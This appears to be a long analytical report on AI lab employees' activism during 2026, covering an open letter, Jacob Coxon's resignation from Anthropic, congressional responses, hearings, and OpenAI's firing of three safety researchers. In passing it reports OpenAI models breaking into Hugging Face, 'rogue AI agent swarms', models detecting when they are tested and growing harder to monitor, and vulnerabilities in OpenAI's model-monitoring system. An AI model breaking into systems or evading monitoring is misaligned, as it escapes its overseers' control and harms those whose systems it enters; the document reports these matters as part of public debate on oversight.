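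Critics also suspected the companies of acting in their own interest. OpenAI and Anthropic could look responsible without immediately giving anything up, and some saw the letter as an attempt by established companies to get rules that would keep out competitors. Altman's admission that OpenAI helped with the wording makes these suspicions harder to dismiss. OpenAI's involvement may also explain why the signers asked for nothing from their employers. At Anthropic, where Amodei signed, employees could also please their boss by signing, so the high signing rate there is hard to interpret.

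The 62 people from Meta who signed "Pacing the Frontier", including its chief scientist, are harder to explain in this way. On the day the letter appeared, Mark Zuckerberg attacked rival labs for filling their public statements with "doom" and told The New York Times that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Meta had also just supported a separate open letter in favour of models whose weights anyone can download.

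### A letter that executives can endorse

One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. The reader thought a letter meant to change government policy would fail because the government did not want to give international bodies control over a military technology, and compared the signers with the physicists who helped build nuclear weapons, then opposed them and had little influence on politicians. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because politicians know they do not understand the subject, and a credible public signal gives them cover to act.

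Events up to July mostly supported the first reader's view. Staff had swayed managers at Google and OpenAI, but the employees' letter to Governor Newsom did not stop him from vetoing SB 1047. Employees can threaten to leave a company that needs them, but they have no comparable threat against a government. The best counterexample is the employees' brief in Anthropic's lawsuit. Judge Lin cited it, though she relied mainly on other evidence.

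Some signers meant the letter as a signal to one another, not as the threat that the reader's objection assumes. Schulman, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to the AI company Thinking Machines, signed to establish "common knowledge" that the labs might need to coordinate. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped that coordination would become possible once people at every lab, in China as well as the US, could see that the others wanted to slow down too. The February letter on military AI was based on the same idea. However, employees of Chinese labs were not among the signers, so the July letter did not show whether they also wanted to slow down.

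Because executives supported the letter, it cannot show what they would do if their staff disagreed with them. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a cruder version of this point: "They could just stop." The signers answered that a company that stops alone will fall behind. But OpenAI had just paused its own training after the Hugging Face break-in, so a lab can evidently stop for a while when it considers the danger serious enough. Mowshowitz accepted the argument about competition, but also thought that each lab would benefit from moving more resources into safety even if no rival followed.

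In personal comments, separate from the statement that the companies endorsed, some signers suggested demands that would have been harder for their employers to accept. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted more transparency about how companies train frontier models and use them internally. Swante Scholz of Google came closest to criticising an employer directly, commenting, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

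The endorsement meant that an OpenAI employee who argued for slowing down could now quote the company's own view that the world might one day need to pace AI. But 267 people still would not give their names to a letter that OpenAI and Anthropic supported. Some may have feared their managers, especially at Meta, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers, a reasonable concern after April.

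### How long staff will have leverage

Mowshowitz urged lab employees to organise soon because they "will likely lose their leverage over time". A threat to resign works because the company cannot easily do without the employees. As AI takes over more of the research, a lab can lose more researchers without slowing down, so the threat becomes weaker. Anthropic's figure for code written by Claude suggests this has already begun, though writing most of the code is not the same as deciding what to build.

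Employees' leverage may not decline steadily. If a lab needs fewer researchers, the few who still direct the AI systems could for a time become harder to replace and have more influence than any one engineer has now. Employees can also tell the public what is happening inside the company, and people will listen to them because they were there. This form of leverage does not depend on their labour, so automation threatens it more slowly, but a lab with fewer researchers also has fewer potential witnesses.

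Holly Elmore's appeals for researchers to quit would lose force on this timetable, since a company would hardly notice their departure. The case for staying to influence the company would also weaken, because managers would have less reason to listen to people they no longer needed. An anonymous Anthropic employee said the debate inside the companies was over whether AI would advance "past our control in two years or four".

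## September 2026: Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He was 27 and had signed "Pacing the Frontier" six weeks earlier. For three years he had worked on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, adding that both were "gambling with our lives".

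He faulted OpenAI and Anthropic for different things. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes him as writing that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, in his view, did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought each company's safety work was too weak for the pressure on its researchers, though he did not call it fake, and he objected to private companies making such a decision alone.

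The day after his post, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected any company under that pressure to "cut corners" eventually. He thought "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead. He also said models were becoming harder to monitor. They often detected when someone was testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". In the remarks reporters quoted, he did not mention a protest or a campaign group as a reason for resigning.

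Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares by leaving, but he still owned OpenAI shares, so he kept some financial interest in the industry he was criticising.

### Why so many people read it

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Two days after the announcement, Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported more than 150 million views. One person can account for several views, but Coxon's posts still reached far more people than those of earlier leavers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 reached about 1 million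 in 48 hours.

Sharma had also warned that "the world is in peril", but he blamed "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and Gizmodo found the threat he described vague and mostly undefined. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike wrote about OpenAI's priorities, whereas Coxon wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". People who had never thought about how OpenAI allocates its computers could understand and repeat Coxon's claim.

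The public was also angrier about AI by September. Lichtenberg reports that a majority opposed data centres for the first time in February and March 2026. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents did not think it was good to build them rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. That may explain why people were ready to hear bad news about AI companies, but it is less clear why somebody worried about an electricity bill would share a post about human extinction. Forlini suggests a more closely related reason, that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer and given people an example of AI going out of control. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also published his own warning a day or two before Coxon's.

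Lichtenberg's other explanation is an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Once a post becomes visible enough, perhaps because of timing or because the right accounts shared it, people repeat it partly because others have. Cascades can spread true claims as well as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that Coxon was right. The explanation probably accounts for some of the difference, but it is hard to test because it would fit equally well if Sharma's post had taken off instead.

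### The colleagues who stayed

Unlike most earlier leavers, Coxon also received immediate public agreement from people still at the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

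Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said that developers carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that they had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

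These replies arrived while the post was still spreading, so nobody can say how much of its audience they brought. They clearly affected the coverage. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) opened with three researchers going public rather than one person quitting. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the writer Cal Newport wrote that the colleagues' agreement was more shocking than the resignation.

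Coxon's leaving and Hubinger's staying each made up for a weakness in the other. Coxon was free to accuse his employer, and he had no Anthropic shares to protect. But he had worked there for only four months and was not a safety researcher, so a sceptic could say he did not know what the safety teams were doing. Hubinger runs one of those teams, so when he said there was no plan, he was describing the state of his own work, and nobody could dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. But he would probably have had a much smaller audience if Coxon had not just quit.

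Coxon's colleagues confirmed only part of what he alleged. Hubinger and Marks agreed that people at the labs feared extinction and that nobody knew how to prevent it. In the passages that reporters quoted, neither repeated the claim that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and Hubinger came close to denying it. A reader who saw only "Jacob is correct here" could easily have missed that difference.

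Hubinger and Marks were answering Coxon directly, so his resignation easily meets the test for influence, though the influence passed from a departing insider to other insiders. It probably did not change their views, or at least not Hubinger's, since Nate Soares of MIRI had already cited Hubinger's frankness in 2025. Hirschman's worry about losing the best critics does not quite fit here, because Coxon's departure gave the remaining critics a reason to speak and a large audience, although his resignation can have this effect only once.

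Anthropic did not immediately respond to reporters, and The Next Web noted that it had issued no corporate response to the resignation. Nobody has reported that it disciplined the three who spoke up. Its filing for a stock market listing did warn of "existential risks to humanity", according to a headline in The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Companies have to disclose serious risks to investors before they list, so the filing might well have included this warning even if Coxon had not resigned.

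### What Coxon and campaigners asked of researchers

In his announcement, Coxon asked other lab researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan took this as a call to follow Coxon's lead, but it is closer to a request to stay and bargain, since people who have resigned are in a poor position to demand better conditions. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) described it more loosely, as asking staff to rethink their work.

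Coxon did what Holly Elmore of PauseAI US had already asked by quitting. Hubinger and Marks did about half of what Soares had already asked, because they described the danger bluntly but did not call for a halt. Coxon's resignation soon provided a test in Congress of PauseAI's claim that such departures help persuade elites.

Forlini reported that people on social media were urging the public to call their legislators and urging more AI workers to speak out. Lab employees were invited to join Michaël Trazzi's September march to San Francisco's City Hall, a middle option because they could attend without resigning or confirming anything about their company.

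People who stayed mostly replied by explaining why the labs carry on. Marks cited commercial pressure and less careful rivals. Coxon had heard the same reasoning at Anthropic and no longer accepted it. Neither man disputed the other's facts, so they disagreed over whether competition is a good enough reason to keep working there. For anyone who accepts the complicity argument, Hubinger makes his position worse by openly giving a numerical estimate of the danger while staying in his job. He could answer that someone has to look for the missing plan.

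### Marketing, vagueness and fear

Some critics thought the warnings were a sales pitch meant to raise Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations and to bring in rules that would favour established companies. Sceptics of the July letter had also suspected the second motive. The timing gave the critics some grounds for suspicion, because both companies were preparing to go public and Anthropic hoped for a valuation of nearly $2 trillion.

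Coxon had anticipated the charge. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, and he said that executives and senior researchers tend to soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. Axios supported him. Its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them "increasingly spooked". His unvested shares also count in his favour, although his OpenAI stock slightly weakens that evidence. Hubinger's comments are harder to explain as marketing. A company about to list might like investors to hear that its product is immensely powerful, but it would be unlikely to want its head of alignment science to tell them that it has no plan for controlling what comes next.

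Other critics accepted that Coxon was sincere but complained that he had given them nothing to check. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted "terrible policy". Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed no private information. Forlini agreed that Coxon had named no project to shut down or law to pass, but thought his lack of detail might make it easier for other researchers to speak without first having to prove a case.

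This is a fair description of the post but less damaging as a criticism, because Coxon was mainly reporting what his colleagues believed and where he thought the race was heading. Hubinger and the others could confirm those beliefs, while his forecast was not something a leaked document could confirm. Coxon also limited his claim, saying in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that AI is safe for people to use today and that the threat comes from more powerful systems.

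Hubinger's number is a personal estimate, as The Next Web pointed out, and many serious researchers would put it far lower, some near zero. Still, it is not eccentric. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems.

### Congress

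Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had tried to stop states from regulating AI, called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, also a Republican, wanted a special session of Congress. According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed a multinational treaty on superintelligence.

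It is tempting to credit Coxon with the bills they then talked about. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) does so, and argues that Hubinger's confirmation made the difference, because Congress had ignored earlier warnings. It does not quote any member who said so. Most of the proposals were older than the resignation:

| Proposal | Before 8 September | Afterwards |
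|---|---|---|
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune: a legal duty to prevent catastrophic harm, and federal power to block unsafe models | Klobuchar promised on 30 July to advance it straight after the August recess | Talks had stalled by 29 September |
| Obernolte and Trahan: the FRONTIER Act, federal oversight of frontier development | Draft text dated 22 July | The sponsors championed it in September |
| Lieu and Moran: a "kill switch" that a human can activate | Introduced in July | Lieu promoted it again |
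| Hawley and Blumenthal: a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Already introduced | The sponsors pressed leaders for a vote |
| Sanders and Casar: a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Sanders had recently proposed a ban | Sanders said that they would introduce a bill soon |

The first of these had the best chance. Semafor reported that the warning had "jolted" some lawmakers awake. Its sources thought the bill by Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was the only one that could pass before 2027, and that the senators might introduce it the following week. But Klobuchar had announced the plan in July (Whitford 2026, for MLex), and the senators had apparently come close to a deal before that. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*, which relayed a report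 by Punchbowl, disagreements with Anthropic had put the proposal on hold. Anthropic wanted the law to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

The September draft still included a power to block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The commerce secretary could also have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, raised concerns within days. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) described a dispute over how far the law should go.

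By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026) that he was frustrated and that the committee could not take up the bill until the last weeks of the old Congress, after the November election. On 7 October Cantwell released her own framework, which included a role for the federal government in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). None of the five proposals in the table appears to have become law by early December.

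In their letter to congressional leaders, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the danger (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). These incidents had persuaded the two senators, or at least the senators expected them to persuade others. A break-in was easier to cite than a researcher's fears. Coxon's resignation probably helped to get the letter noticed, and Solender credits the warnings with reviving several older bills.

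Some members remained unpersuaded. A senior Democrat in Congress, speaking anonymously to Solender, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee on AI, partly so that their staff would not have to learn the subject. Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the kill switch bill, wanted prudent policymaking because "we need AI to flourish".

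The people who could schedule a vote were harder to persuade. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess, and warned against smothering American innovation. On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", after asking when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. Like the marketing critics, Trump distrusted the companies, but he thought regulation would ruin them rather than make them rich, as the critics believed.

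Many Democrats described AI as something to work on in 2027 if they won a majority. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee on AI, which Ted Lieu had also suggested privately to House leaders. Bernie Sanders arranged a closed briefing for senators on 16 September with Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, according to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

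### The hearings

On 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley. In his published testimony, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he twice quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher who still worked on making OpenAI's models more capable. Selsam had written publicly that he barely looked at raw code any more and that "models will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". Because Kokotajlo no longer worked at OpenAI, he relied on a current employee to describe what the work was now like.

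He also made recommendations of the kind Forlini had wanted from Coxon. He said that OpenAI had let the research group METR investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on its premises, and he asked for much more transparency. By recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about half of their computing power on AI research and development. He argued that cutting this to something like 10% would slow the race to automate research and free up capacity for safety work and customers. Amodei and Altman had both agreed on the need to pace the frontier, but Kokotajlo said that they had not meaningfully done so and that the government should step in.

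Five days later, Coxon testified voluntarily before all 51 members of the New York City Council. Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*, reports that he now thought humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path. He gave a little more detail than he had on X, describing his last work at Anthropic as an effort to "automate" himself and saying that AI wrote most of the code at these companies and people "do not check it that carefully anymore".

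Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, gave the council an unusually detailed account of trying to change a company from inside. He had opposed Google's new Pentagon deal, which he said had no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, a 25-page document of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed it to two senior policy executives, who, Turner said, "never finished evaluating it", and Google signed in the meantime. Unlike the employees who opposed Project Maven, Turner did not have many signatures or bad press to support his case. His account, which is only one side of the story, suggests that Google could ignore his document without much consequence.

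OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sent representatives, but only after the council speaker, Julie Menin, warned that she could subpoena them. Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. According to Gioino, none of the companies could say how big the risk was. Hubinger had published his own estimate less than a month earlier.

Menin's proposals included giving whistleblowers part of any penalty the city recovered from an AI company after they reported a violation. That could offset some of the value of the shares an employee loses by speaking out. Coxon would have received nothing, because he had not accused anyone of breaking a law.

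## October to December 2026: firings at OpenAI and their effect

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Unlike Jacob Coxon, who had chosen to leave Anthropic and testified in New York four days after the report, they had wanted to stay. Two of them talked to outsiders as part of their work. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

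### Three researchers, three explanations

All three had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Wang had coined the word "pacing". She had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute and helped to run OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside safety lab. Korbak, who had come from Anthropic, was trying to find out why OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor. He was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate how its models broke into Hugging Face. Balesni worked on that investigation too.

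By their own accounts, OpenAI gave Korbak, Balesni and Wang different reasons for firing them. Korbak wrote on X that a manager told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no examples and put nothing in writing. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. According to Balesni in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. Wang's dismissal concerned an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it failed to do so. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

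Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies and published the letter on 8 October. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* said that the firings had frightened their former colleagues, because if normal conduct could suddenly cost people their jobs, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". It asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to stop making its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

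OpenAI evidently had these requests before they became public. On 7 October an unnamed research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with them and did not fire people for raising concerns. Two days later OpenAI said publicly that it had acted after a "thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

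### What each side has left unproved

OpenAI has not disclosed publicly what information it accuses the three of mishandling, who received it or when. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Without more detail, nobody outside the company can check that claim, and the researchers can hardly rebut it. OpenAI may have honest reasons for saying so little, since describing leaked information could disclose it again and employers rarely discuss dismissals in detail.

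According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 22 October that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in chats with the outside safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the firings.

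People who worry about hackers often set their messages to disappear, and researchers investigating a break-in have reason to worry. But deleting the messages also destroys the record that could show whether anyone passed on a secret, which makes it harder for OpenAI to prove its charge and for the researchers to clear themselves.

The researchers have not shown that OpenAI's reasons were a pretext. They rely mostly on their own memories of the exit conversations, and Balesni's belief that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests is a claim about what managers were thinking. Part of their letter also helps OpenAI's case somewhat. They wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time", and that Korbak had tried to follow them "as they then stood". So Korbak could have broken a rule in good faith, and a manager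 could have sincerely believed he had done wrong. Dismissal is still a harsh penalty for breaking a rule that the company was still writing.

Balesni's defence should be easier to check. He says he worked with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI can ask the people involved, but it did not address these claims in its general statement.

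### Where approved contact ends

At OpenAI's invitation, METR had examined internal records of the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research. The two groups published a report in late August on the attack's scale and how the models had behaved. In a separate three-week pilot that ended on 11 August, they tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models, and METR reported vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected live systems, but METR had not verified this.

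Nobody disputes that Korbak was allowed to talk to METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. The dispute is over how much he could say, whether he could say it on Signal, and whether OpenAI could object afterwards. An investigator needs an insider who will mention which records are missing and which explanations to doubt. If the insider may hand over only documents that managers have approved, the company is choosing the evidence against itself. But OpenAI has a fair point that a contact person who shares whatever he thinks useful is disclosing things the company never agreed to disclose.

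Balesni had the more delicate job of trying to get rival companies to commit to preserving chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something harmful. In July 2025 the three researchers co-authored a paper arguing that the method was useful but fragile, because future models might reason in ways that nobody can read.

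To negotiate such a commitment, companies need some idea of what the others are building, which is the information they guard most closely. On 1 September The Information published an article about concerns over monitoring Astra. The three deny being its source and say it undermined their work on limits across the industry. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had publicly said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that people cannot monitor. Balesni may therefore have lost his job over how he pursued a goal that the company's chief scientist supported.

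### Evaluators, regulators and the press

Insiders who want to tell outsiders about a danger have three main channels, and the firings have made the choice between them harder.

| Channel | Who decides what the insider may share | Protection for the insider | What it has achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved evaluators, such as METR | The company, which can also end their access | Company policy, which OpenAI says the three broke | Published findings on the Hugging Face break-in and on OpenAI's monitoring |
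| Regulators, such as California's attorney general | The law | California's SB 53, for some safety staff | Little that the public can see so far |
| Journalists and campaigners | The insider | Very little | The end of OpenAI's lifetime ban on criticism by former staff |

Approved evaluators can study far more evidence than a leaker could take, and they have the expertise to understand it. But they cannot force a company to give them access, and they can do little for an employee who gets into trouble for helping them. METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings. It may have known nothing about them, but an evaluator that needs a company's permission to keep working there has good reason to stay out of its personnel disputes.

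Korbak and Balesni did the kind of work that SB 53 was meant to cover, but the law does not protect employees who report to evaluators. An employee who discovered a catastrophic danger could therefore be safer telling the state than METR, even if the company had invited METR to investigate.

Journalists work faster than either, and in 2024 they got OpenAI to change its exit agreements within about a week. Their stories can also hurt people who use the approved channels, because a company looking for the source of a leak will naturally start with employees who already talk to outsiders.

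Employees can also raise concerns inside the company. In its 2024 reply to the Right to Warn letter, OpenAI cited its hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, Axios reported. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* noted that the committee included many of the company's directors. The three researchers addressed their 2026 letter to that committee, among others, but by then they no longer worked at OpenAI.

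### Quieter or more organised?

Wang wrote on X that she feared others would follow "unless the employees take a stand now", and that the message to anyone who worked closely with outside safety groups was "you could be next". Korbak and colleagues ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a slogan that many employees had posted in November 2023, when they forced the board to bring Altman back.

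According to the three fired researchers, 394 OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", up from 330 on the day it appeared, so a network for a collective response existed. But no comparable staff letter appears to have followed the firings, and early news reports included far more comment from the company and the three than from their colleagues or staff at other labs. Employees who signed in July were agreeing with a statement that OpenAI endorsed, whereas defending the three meant telling the company that it had fired them unfairly, without knowing what its investigators had found.

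Frightened employees would have kept quiet, but so would those who thought OpenAI probably had a good case or who preferred to complain to their managers. The best sign of unease is that OpenAI sent the memo to staff before the researchers went public, which suggests that people were already asking questions. Forlini also described a debate "inside the walls of OpenAI". This shows that staff were discussing the firings, but not that they had stopped raising concerns. It would be more useful to know whether researchers still volunteer to deal with METR, or whether they publish less with outsiders than before.

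The case also gave an argument to legislators who wanted stronger protection for AI whistleblowers, but it does not appear to have advanced Senator Grassley's bill, which had been in committee since May 2025. The three are hard for campaigners to present as heroes, because they praised OpenAI's mission, wrote of their "utmost respect" for former colleagues and asked for closer cooperation with the company. A campaigner who used them as proof that OpenAI is wicked would make it easier for managers to suspect the next researcher who talks to outsiders.

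### Did public hostility cause the firings?

Campaigners who favor cooperation have a plausible theory that attacks on a company make its managers see any contact with outsiders as betrayal. The timing of the firings fits this theory, as they came about three weeks after Coxon's resignation set off the largest wave of public anger the labs had faced. OpenAI's 2025 subpoena to Encode, which asked for Encode's private messages with former OpenAI employees, is an earlier sign of such suspicion.

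Much of the other evidence does not fit this account. The contacts in dispute were with evaluators and researchers, and no public evidence connects the three with a protest group. On 12 September, four days after Coxon's announcement, Altman promised independent evaluators continuing access similar to that of employees. OpenAI was therefore widening its approved channel when public hostility was greatest. As of late October, it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

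OpenAI had also dismissed safety researchers over outside contact before it faced many protesters. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

Commercial secrecy explains more of these events. If OpenAI was looking for the source of The Information's article, that would explain the phone searches, the suspicion about intellectual property and perhaps the interest in Wang's access to an executive's inbox. It would also explain why three people with such different stories lost their jobs in the same week. OpenAI has not said this is what happened, and the researchers deny the leak.

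Security alone is a weaker explanation. The July break-in would have given a company good reason to tighten its rules on messaging and access, but that does not explain why it needed to dismiss people who had been investigating the break-in.

Internal politics is harder to rule out. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had tried to remove Altman. According to *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*, he said the company told him that the security memo he had sent to the board was why he was fired and not just warned. In 2026 the three researchers complained of a rumour about a "board-level memo" that nobody had raised with them.

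The Wall Street Journal reported another disputed dismissal in February 2026. In early January OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) counted at least four senior people leaving OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that week, some of them very publicly.

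In 2024 and twice in 2026, OpenAI said it had fired someone for misconduct, and that person pointed instead to a disagreement over policy. This pattern should make people suspicious of OpenAI, but it does not prove that the stated reasons were false. Employees who fight hard over policy may also be more willing to break rules, and managers may look more closely for violations by people who annoy them.

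Public hostility could still have had an indirect effect. By September, a leak from OpenAI could reach a very large audience and several Senate offices within a day, so managers had more reason to fear leaks. That would make them stricter with everyone who talked to outsiders, including evaluators, but nobody at OpenAI has said this happened.

### Shares that staff can sell

Anthropic employees had a new reason for caution in November. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, with an offer price of $83 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). By 4 December they were up about 45%, Fortune reported. An employee's 10,000 vested shares would have risen in value from $830,000 to about $1.2 million.

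Most staff probably could not sell their shares yet. Companies that list usually agree with their banks on a lock-up, a period of often up to 180 days in which insiders may not sell, though it sometimes ends in stages. A full 180 days would run until the middle of May 2027. Until the lock-up ends, employees who warn the public about Anthropic's models may be lowering the price of shares they cannot sell. The listing does give them one new protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected securities fraud to regulators, to Congress or to their own managers. This could cover a researcher who believes the company has misled investors about its risks.

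Some of the money will go to charity. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that employees had pledged shares worth billions and that the company had promised to match them. Drake Thomas, who looked into the powers of Anthropic's trust in 2025, had pledged half of his shares. Nobody knows how much will reach AI safety groups, but many Anthropic employees joined because they feared the technology, so they are likely donors.

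Pledging to donate shares makes a donor's interest in the share price less selfish but doesn't remove it. An employee who intends to give away half of their stock can justify staying silent on the grounds that a public warning would lower the value of the donation. Groups expecting these donations have a similar conflict, since a successful campaign to halt frontier training would reduce the amount they receive. The field has already faced a milder version of this conflict, because Dustin Moskovitz, who funded Open Philanthropy, was an early investor in Anthropic.

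Groups can reduce the conflict of interest by selling donated shares at once and publishing how much they receive from lab employees. It is harder to influence which groups get the money. An Anthropic engineer is much more likely to support AI safety researchers than to support Holly Elmore, who has said she will not be friends with people who work at AI labs. The gentler groups could therefore grow much faster than the confrontational ones, even if no donor asks for a favour.
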